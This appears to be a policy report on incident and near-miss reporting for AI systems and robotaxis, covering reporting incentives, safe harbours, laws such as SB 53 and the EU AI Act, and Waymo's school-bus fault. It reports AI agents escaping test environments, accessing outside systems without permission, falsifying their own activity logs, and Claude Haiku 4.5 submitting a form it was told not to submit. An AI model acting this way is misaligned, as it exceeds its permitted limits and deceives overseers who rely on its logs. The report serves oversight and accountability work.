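A robotaxi company can limit its cars to certain streets and weather, and treat any drive outside those limits as a fault. General-purpose models have no comparable limits, and their use can change without a new release. OpenAI says that by the time of the GPT-4o update, people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

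For agents, the October practices partly replace the operating domain with limits for each task. Under these practices, operators should state the task's scope and any restrictions, and give the agent only the access it needs. But written limits can be incomplete, as in Philadelphia, or the agent can misjudge whether an action would cross them. In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

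A reviewer who sees only that an agent submitted a form cannot tell whether the agent stayed within its assigned task. The reviewer also needs to see the instructions and permissions that applied at the time.

### Outputs that engineers cannot reproduce

A chatbot usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time, an engineer who repeats the question 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing that answer, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. It would therefore be a mistake to close a complaint because a few attempts failed to reproduce it.

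The cause of a failure may also lie outside the conversation. One of the 2025 Claude bugs appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations the computer ran and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. That seems sensible when a correction is easy to make and the complaints fit a known fault. If the correction is hard to make, engineers have to rely more on records made at the time, including the server and software settings.

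To repeat an event involving an agent, engineers may have to restore everything the agent acted on. A website may have changed since the event, and repeating a real submission could do more harm, so engineers need a copy of the environment that is cut off from outside systems.

### Evidence held by several firms

A hospital might use a chatbot from a software company that rents a model from its developer and runs it on a cloud provider's servers. The developer knows the model's version, the software company knows what instructions and tools it added, and the hospital knows what happened to the patient. In the Claude case, the share of requests sent to the wrong servers also varied by platform, peaking at 16% for Sonnet 4 overall but at only 0.18% on Amazon's service. A customer who used only Amazon's service would have had little reason to believe the complaints.

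More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed such problems at a workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings in November. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted contracts that specify when suppliers must notify one another, and common formats for incident reports. They also recommended detailed records of which models, data sources and suppliers each system depends on. An organisation that learns of a fault in a model could use these records to find out which of its systems use that model.

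NIST's presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a government authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Most near misses are probably too minor or too uncertain for a formal report, so continuous exchange would suit them better. NIST is also considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, as part of an update to its main incident response guide. This guidance could cover the many failures of deployed systems that involve neither a cyberattack nor an agent in training.

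Even good agreements between firms would miss some events. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or fitted values, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Matias and Zhang point out that developers then have difficulty observing incidents, and they propose collecting reports from the whole supply chain. If a small company runs such a model itself and an agent nearly deletes its customers' records, the only evidence may be in that company's logs.

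## Why do people and companies report or stay silent, and what does the law require?

A small company whose AI agent nearly deletes its customers' records can fix the permission check and tell nobody. Other companies that run the same model then learn nothing from it. In many near misses, the few people who know what happened have something to lose by reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to others. A reporting system has to reduce that loss or make reporting compulsory.

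### Why hospital staff leave events unreported

Reporting systems in US hospitals have missed many cases of patient harm. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified cases of harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. The inspectors asked the hospitals about 266 of these cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% were there. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events.

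All these patients were harmed. Hospitals probably overlook an even larger share of near misses, because those leave no injury to find later.

Hospitals said that staff did not consider what happened to be harm in 46% of the missed events, and that the hospital did not normally record events of that kind in 18%. Fear of punishment was not the main reason they gave, though staff may be reluctant to admit fear to a federal inspector. Even so, a promise of immunity would not make anyone report an event that they regard as normal. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* (Lee, 2021) found that the nine nurses interviewed often failed to recognise near misses and were confused about how to report them. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but clear definitions with examples would help with both.

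People also stop reporting if nothing changes afterwards. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals investigated 17 of 48 captured events and made changes after 11. If those figures are typical, a nurse who files a report has less than a one in four chance of seeing a change.

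### What successful reporting systems have in common

Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, looked outside medicine for systems that had overcome these problems. They reviewed 25, interviewed directors and designers, and compared 12 in detail, mostly from aviation and nuclear power. The federal government had set up seven of the 12, but participation in those seven was voluntary. Ten of the 12 were confidential, meaning staff knew who sent a report but did not reveal it, and two were anonymous. All 12 encouraged people to describe events in their own words. Most gave feedback to their users, and some offered legal immunity for prompt reports.

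The barriers that Barach and Small list are extra work, scepticism, lack of trust, fear of reprisals and the poor record of existing systems. The features they associate with success address these fairly directly:

- a form that is easy to complete
- quick and useful feedback
- experts from the same profession, working for an independent organisation, to collect and analyse the reports
- confidentiality or de-identification
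- as much immunity as is practical
- lasting support from senior managers.

Barach and Small also found that people report because they identify with those who might be hurt next time, or because describing a mistake helps them learn from it.

The list is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison relies partly on people who ran the systems, and it includes no matched group of failed systems. If failed systems also had easy forms and confidentiality, those features would not explain the successes. The link with trust has somewhat better support, since Barach and Small say that aviation reporting fell noticeably when trust between the parties weakened.

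### A company's decision

A company deciding whether to disclose a near miss has to consider lawyers, investors and competitors. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* describes how fear of lawsuits and regulators inhibits learning in computer security. A report may also give customers a reason to leave, or show rivals how a product works.

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. Suppose reporting a near miss costs a company *R*. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that someone finds out anyway, and the discovery then costs it *H*. A company that considers only its own costs will report if

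*R* < *q* × *H*.

Suppose reporting costs a company $2 million and a discovered cover-up costs it $20 million. The company then reports only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. When a permission check blocks an agent inside the company's own network, nobody outside has any evidence, so the chance may be closer to 1%. The expected cost of staying silent is then $200,000, a tenth of the cost of reporting.

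The government can change each of these numbers. Protecting those who report lowers *R*. Fines raise *H*. Under the EU AI Act, they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. Rules that require companies to keep logs or mark their agents' traffic raise *q* by making it easier to trace an event to its source.

Protecting employees who speak up also raises *q*. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who disclose information about a developer of highly capable models. The employee must believe in good faith that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Near misses are usually far less serious, so an engineer who reports one outside the company may have no protection under this law.

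The formula also leaves out some of the reasons companies have to share information. For example, each company can learn from the others' failures if the others also report. Several leading AI developers already have an agreement to share information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) says the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but details of how the companies use it are unclear. These categories would not obviously include a chatbot that often gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

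### Learning and accountability

A single report rarely works well both for preventing accidents and for holding someone responsible. Preventing the next accident requires a frank account of the last near miss, while a regulator or court assigning responsibility needs names, evidence and the power to demand answers. An engineer writing to colleagues might say, "I skipped the last test because the release was late." If the same report could become evidence in a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would probably want to see it first, and that sentence might be removed.

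In a just culture, an organisation tells people in advance which acts it will punish. To decide where to draw the line, managers often ask whether a colleague with the same training, under the same pressure, might have done the same thing. If so, punishing one person is unlikely to prevent a repeat. If a pharmacist picks up the wrong box because two drugs have nearly identical packaging, the remedy is to change the packaging or store the drugs apart. If the pharmacist was drunk, the hospital should discipline the pharmacist and also ask why nobody noticed.

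People who know that an event ended badly tend to judge the decisions before it more harshly. Barach and Small count the absence of this bias as an advantage of near misses, because no injured patient influences the reviewers' view of the mistake. However, it is harder to judge whether conduct deserves protection when a company is responsible than when a person is. If a manager releases a model before the safety tests are finished, the decision is deliberate even though nobody intends any harm. The engineer who carried it out may deserve protection even if the company does not.

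Many industries keep voluntary or confidential reporting separate from mandatory reporting or enforcement. Barach and Small cite *To Err is Human*, a US Institute of Medicine report that recommended mandatory reporting alongside voluntary reporting of near misses. In aviation, NASA receives the confidential reports and the FAA enforces the rules. Nuclear power has a separate programme where staff can report, without penalty, events that had no consequences.

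An event can move from the confidential system to the mandatory one. Suppose a chatbot company confidentially reports a wrong dose as a near miss, then learns that another user took the same dose and went to hospital. The company should now have to file a mandatory report, and investigators should be able to obtain the conversation logs. But they should not be able to use the confidential report against the company, or companies would wait to be sure nobody was hurt before reporting anything.

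A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported five of the 15 events in its sample that they had recorded internally and had to report to outside authorities. The sample is small, but it supports Barach and Small's view that all reporting is to some extent voluntary.

#### Hiding who reported

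Anonymous reports protect people best, but analysts cannot call the sender to ask what happened next. Barach and Small suggest that a new system may need to start with anonymous reports and move to confidential ones once people trust it.

De-identification works well in aviation because there are so many pilots. Thousands of people could have written a report about a misheard clearance on the approach to a busy airport. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a report that an agent escaped from a test environment and broke into a model-hosting site would identify the agent's developer to anyone who follows the news, even with every name removed. An exchange could publish the technical cause without describing the incident, or wait and combine several cases, but waiting leaves other companies exposed to the same fault.

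### Should AI companies have the protection that pilots have?

Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. His main point is that collections built from news stories record incidents after the harm is done. A report of how someone prevented a serious incident could help others avoid one, but developers will not share such reports without an incentive.

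Others have proposed encouraging reports with a safe harbour, which is a rule that shields someone from legal penalties if they meet set conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes an incentive in which developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, recommends a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It combines this with compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of the serious ones.

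#### Objections

A pilot who claims immunity is an individual who made an inadvertent mistake and, having been on board the aircraft, has a strong personal reason not to repeat it. A company can decide how much testing to pay for, and its executives are rarely in danger themselves. If reporting protected the company from lawsuits, it might find filing reports cheaper than running more tests. Its lawyers could also report every doubtful event as a precaution, which would make the important ones harder to find.

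Outsiders also have fewer ways to check what happens in AI than in aviation. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* points out that radar shows controllers where aircraft are whether or not anyone files a report, and argues that a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no similar leverage. The reader also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the disclosures of 2026. One of the reader's examples is ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that escaped during training. A cloud firewall detected the activity, and the team at first took it for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only by comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records, then described it in a long technical paper that journalists did not notice for months.

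Silence is therefore poor evidence that nothing has happened. As of July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that other developers might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Meta later disclosed that its agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

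#### An account with limits set by the company

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it would be to decide what a company must do to earn protection. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what its agents had done, though no law required it to. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards, internal investigation and fixes had worked.

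The resulting reports were valuable because they revealed how hundreds of agents had cooperated, which other developers needed to know. But they could not establish what OpenAI knew in May or whether it should have stopped the tests, because the investigators had agreed not to ask those questions. If the company had received immunity in exchange for this account, it would have been protected on both questions. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation, which a broad safe harbour might have prevented.

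A narrower protection seems more defensible. It could stop regulators and opponents in court from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to use logs, emails and witnesses. Someone harmed by an agent could still sue. The company would lose the protection if it left out important facts, deleted records, or failed to correct a fault it had reported. Employees could have stronger protection than their employer, which is closer to what aviation does for pilots.

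In the earlier example, such a rule might reduce the cost of reporting from $2 million to $500,000. That still exceeds the $200,000 expected cost of silence, so the company would keep quiet. If rules on logs and whistleblowers also raised the chance of discovery from 1% to 5%, the expected cost of silence would rise to $1 million and the company would report. The figures are invented, but they suggest that protection will have little effect on events that nobody else can detect.

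### Who should receive the reports?

A regulator can demand missing details, check the answers and order a correction, but it can also fine the company, which makes a frank report less likely. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the purposes of the EU's reporting duty as early warning, accountability, quick correction and public transparency. These aims conflict because a company that expects to be held to account has a reason to reveal as little as the rules allow. LexBlog notes that California exempts the reports it receives from the state's public-records law. This reduces the conflict slightly, because competitors and claimants cannot simply request copies.

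A neutral public body such as NASA has no power to punish, so people may tell it more. It also cannot make anyone act on the reports, as the helicopter route near Washington showed. No public body plays this role for AI across all industries. The closest are the NIST and NSA centres that accept voluntary reports under the October 2026 practices, but they mainly deal with highly capable agents.

Industry has proposed an exchange of its own. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal that contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other organisations drafted in August 2026. Members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, and notify the organisations affected. Reviewers would look at the whole system, including its tools, its monitoring and the people operating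 it. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would face fixed deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers.

Engineers could run a published test against their own systems the same day, which makes it more useful than a written warning. Companies may also speak more freely to people who do similar work. The proposal says no single vendor should control the findings. But TinyFish, a technology company, points out on its blog that reports would go to the alliance instead of an independent third party, and that the draft has no safe harbour for those who report. A company might hesitate to describe its worst failure to an exchange that includes its rivals.

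Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who wrote the CircleID article, is concerned that governments would be only "non-controlling observers" in SAFE, and he finds no international public institution in the draft. He once reported himself to NASA after his light aircraft clipped restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of his instructions. He trusted NASA because it was public and had no commercial interest. He wants SAFE's reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions for information that would be dangerous to publish. Otherwise, developers outside the alliance would go on making mistakes that its members already understand.

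His rule would help people who run freely available models and may have no connection with SAFE. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer without any leverage, Accascina replied that it would be a common system of record where none exists. This modest claim is probably fair.

#### A mixed system

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents to an outside body, people inside the field could voluntarily report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report through a third channel. All three would use the same basic categories so that analysts could compare reports. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend improvements, as the NTSB does for transport.

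Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draw on experience in other industries. They find that relying on voluntary reports in US healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend automatic data collection, which would help with events that nobody thinks to report. But their general description of an AI incident requires someone to have suffered harm, so a mandatory system that used it would leave near misses entirely to voluntary reporting.

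A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and keep near-miss reports voluntary. GovAI would require near-miss reports too. A duty to report every near miss would be impossible to enforce. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports for a short list of severe near misses that companies can define precisely, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, and leave the rest voluntary. Nuclear plants and mines already have such lists.

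### Legal duties

The table compares four laws. Most of them require reports only after serious harm.

| Law | Events covered | Deadline | Recipient | Are near misses covered? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, involving high-risk AI | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive events | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | No | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
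| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most capable models, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Few | From January 2027 |
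| FDA device-reporting rule, for manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | FDA | Yes, if the device malfunctioned | Yes |

The European dates come from an amending law that took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), duties for high-risk systems in areas listed in the Act, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems in the listed areas that are already on sale by then must meet the high-risk requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Those used by public authorities have a separate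 deadline.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. GovAI says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn.

Of the four laws, the FDA's rule covers near misses best. If a nurse notices that an infusion pump has calculated ten times the right dose and stops it, the manufacturer must report the malfunction even though the patient is unharmed. A similar rule for cars would have to mention dangerous outputs as well as malfunctions. Otherwise it could leave out the case of the driver who brakes for a man with a bicycle, which California's reports of system failures might also leave out.

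*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law that would require incident reporting and independent audits, and would override state law in three areas.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

At a hearing of the California Assembly on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local quotes no detailed reasons from him. The office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

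The wording of the law explains most of this. It defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

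Nobody died or was injured in the breach. Under this law, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the breach fell far short of that. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the law covers loss of control only if somebody is physically hurt.

The part about deception is less clear, because it does not require any harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, and the outside investigators say the agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs. One could argue that a hacking test is not designed to produce false logs, but the state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.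 Snow answered before the investigators published their findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that a broader bill of his that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. When a law covers so few events, a lack of reports could mean that nothing serious happened or that companies are ignoring the law.

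OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover some near misses, because it includes conduct that "could" have these effects. But in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring, and the state would learn of an event only if the amendment also required companies to report what they found.

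## How is a reported failure corrected in a learned component?

A report helps prevent further failures only once someone finds and removes the cause. Public documents show most of this process for Waymo's robotaxis, which repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and 2026. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged arm with a stop sign) extended, because children may be crossing. The cars hit nobody, but some of these incidents were clearly near misses.

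### How the events came to light

Waymo's own monitoring found the first event the company links to the fault. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on 22 September 2025 and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that a media report of the Atlanta event led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought earlier cases were very likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

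The Atlanta event also prompted the Austin school district to review its bus camera recordings. It found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of its bus drivers had told the district about them.

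### Ranking the reports and keeping the evidence

Reviewers should rank a report by the worst harm that could realistically have followed. Ranking by actual outcomes would put all the school bus events below a scraped bumper. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes at least 22 recordings, with children visible in seven. In one Austin event, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

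Reviewers also have to ask which barriers remained. Waymo says that the sensors its cars use to detect people and avoid collisions stayed fully functional while the cars passed the buses. That safeguard is real but limited. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact. The company's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. No school bus appears to have been involved, but a child who steps out from in front of a bus can be just as hard to see in time.

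Next, someone has to secure the evidence before the company overwrites it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which the agency sent to Waymo on 3 December, is a good checklist. For each event it asks for:

- the exact software version
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go
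- any exchange with remote staff
- how Waymo first learned of the event.

The school district's videos show what a car did, but only Waymo knows which software the car was running. By 17 November, Waymo had replaced that software in every affected car.

### Reproducing the event and finding others like it

Engineers can replay a recording through the original version to check whether it again decides to drive on, and through the new version to test a correction. If the new version waits, the rest of the recording no longer matches the situation, because the other traffic was reacting to a car that drove on. Engineers need to simulate what happens from that point, and the result depends on their assumptions about what the other drivers would have done.

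They also need to search past logs for similar events, since 20 of them would suggest a pattern rather than a fluke. They might look for every time a car moved while a bus's stop arm was out. That search would miss cases where the software failed to recognise the arm, so an independent record, such as footage from the buses' own cameras, is a valuable check.

In October 2025, Waymo's engineers were analysing an increase in how often its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and they identified a fault. The company later linked 12 citations to that fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. There was probably more than one cause, because even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the 19 violations in the Austin school district remain unexplained. Atlanta's schools had also counted nine violations by late January 2026. Their count starts in May 2025, three months before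 the software release that Waymo blames.

### Finding the cause

In written software, an engineer can run the program one line at a time until it does something wrong, and then change that line. In a learned component, a very large number of fitted values together produce each output, and usually no single value is wrong. Engineers can instead change the input, such as by dimming the bus's lights or moving the bus back a metre, and see whether the decision changes. This shows what the model responds to in that scene, but not how training produced the response or what training data would correct it. To find out, they could retrain the model without some of its data, but that is expensive, and two training runs can give different models even on the same data.

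NHTSA seems to have expected this difficulty. In its letter, it asks Waymo to explain each decision briefly and, where video cannot fully explain the car's behaviour, to add views of what the perception and planning software was doing.

Comparing versions is often quicker. Waymo's software already had features that kept its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road.

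This fits Dobbe's argument that engineers should look for hazards in the whole system. Moving out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better on average, but the combination was dangerous near a stopped school bus. It is unclear from the recall report whether the new method was learned, though automated cars commonly use learned prediction software. The cars had recognised the buses and slowed for them, so training on more pictures of buses would not have corrected the fault.

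#### An event with a different cause

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

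Dobbe cites Leveson's rule that an operator's error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so the investigation should not end with the employee who gave the wrong answer. Investigators would need to know how clearly the employee could see the stop arms, how long they had to answer, and whether the other cars driving past made the bus look inactive. They should also ask why one person's "No" was enough to send the car on.

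The table gives possible causes for an event of this kind. They are illustrations, not findings.

| Source of the fault | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The software predicts that the bus is waiting for the car to move. | Change or retrain the prediction software. |
| Data | The training recordings include few buses with a certain pattern of lights. | Collect recordings of those buses. |
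| Interface | The stop arm is too small to see on the remote employee's screen. | Show a larger image and a longer clip. |
| Procedure | One answer is enough to send the car past a possible school bus. | Require a second person to agree. |
| Person | The employee has not learned what an active school bus looks like. | Improve the training of staff. |

Retraining helps directly with only the first two. The November update changed what a car does when it judges that it is in another vehicle's way. That behavior does not seem to have been the problem on 12 January, when the car stopped correctly and requested help.

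### Limiting use while the cause remains

Until a correction is ready, the company can narrow the operating domain or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Going back also restores the earlier version's faults, though, and Atlanta's count suggests that Waymo's cars had already passed school buses before the August release.

On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo in writing to narrow its cars' operating domain by keeping them off the road while students were getting on and off buses. Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's spokesman said Waymo refused (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

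Waymo had reasons not to pause service during school hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Waymo also says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If its passengers had switched to human-driven cars during those hours, a pause could have made the streets more dangerous. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says human drivers had been illegally passing school buses in Austin more than 10,000 times a year.

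The district's police replied that people rarely reoffend after a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," their assistant chief told The Texas Tribune (2026). But a ticket corrects only one driver, whereas every Waymo car runs much the same software. The fairest comparison is the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. Waymo says that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country, but most known violations come from two districts, so dividing the known violations by the national figure would be misleading. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had encountered, which would help to calculate the rate.

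In two later recalls, Waymo did restrict its cars before correcting the fault. One fault could let the cars drive into floodwater on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the remedy. The other fault could let the cars enter closed construction zones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving. Waymo may have acted differently in the school-bus case because it believed it had already corrected that fault when the district wrote. The next violation, reported on 1 December, was good evidence against that belief. A pause limited to school hours would then have been a modest precaution.

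### Correcting the whole kind of failure

The recall changed the software so that it no longer prioritised moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also made other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses. A rule of this kind should apply at every bus the car recognises, including buses unlike those in the failed cases.

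Correcting recognition is harder. If engineers add the 19 Austin recordings to a training set of 10 million, the recordings may have almost no effect. If the engineers give them much more weight, the model may learn to stop on those streets, or for that district's buses in that light, and still fail in similar situations elsewhere. A test on the same 19 recordings would not reveal this, because the model would pass all of them.

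To avoid this, engineers can collect or simulate many variations on the failure, such as buses from other makers, low sun, and a stop arm half hidden by a truck. They also need examples where the car should drive on, such as a parked bus with its lights off, or the car may learn to stop at every yellow vehicle. Engineers should keep some of the original failures out of training to test the result. In December 2025, Waymo and the Austin district collected data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that the company was also trying to improve recognition.

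### Checking what the correction breaks

A change that removes one failure can cause another. A car that always stays stopped for a school bus may block a fire engine, which is the kind of problem Waymo's original features were meant to avoid. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* notes that letting a chatbot retrieve documents can make its answers more accurate but also exposes it to prompt injection.

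Engineers run the new version on a large set of old test cases, a practice called regression testing. The total score can hide newly broken cases. If an update corrects 300 cases and breaks 200 that used to work, the score improves by 100, so engineers have to look at each newly broken case. Choosing the test cases is also hard, as Waymo's August release shows. The release changed how the software predicted other road users in general, and a test set without stopped school buses would not have revealed the problem.

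A staged release can catch frequent new faults before they reach every car. Waymo installed the correction gradually between 5 and 17 November. But a small first stage provides little evidence of whether a rare fault has been fixed. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault came at about 1.7 a week across the fleet. At that rate, a tenth of the fleet would be expected to receive about 0.1 citations in four days, so there would be a 91% chance of seeing none even if the correction did nothing.

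### Did the fix work?

If events happen independently and conditions stay the same, the chance of seeing none when *λ* are expected is e^(−*λ*). Suppose a company expects 10 events a month at the old rate and sees none in the month after a fix. If the fix had no effect, the chance of this would be e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. If the company expected only one event, the chance would be e^(−1), about 37%, so a month without events is weak evidence that the fix worked. The chance falls to 5% at about three expected events, which is also why *n* tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

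A partial improvement takes longer to detect. If a fix halves the rate of events, a company has to wait until about 20 would have happened at the old rate to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The update did not completely fix the problem in Austin. The school district reported its 20th violation two weeks after the update had reached every affected car, and had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Violations had earlier averaged about 1.5 a week. At that rate, the district would have recorded about nine in the roughly six school weeks after the fix, excluding holidays, but it recorded five. If the rate had not changed, the chance of five or fewer would be about 12%. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement", and the Austin figures are consistent with that but too small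 to confirm it.

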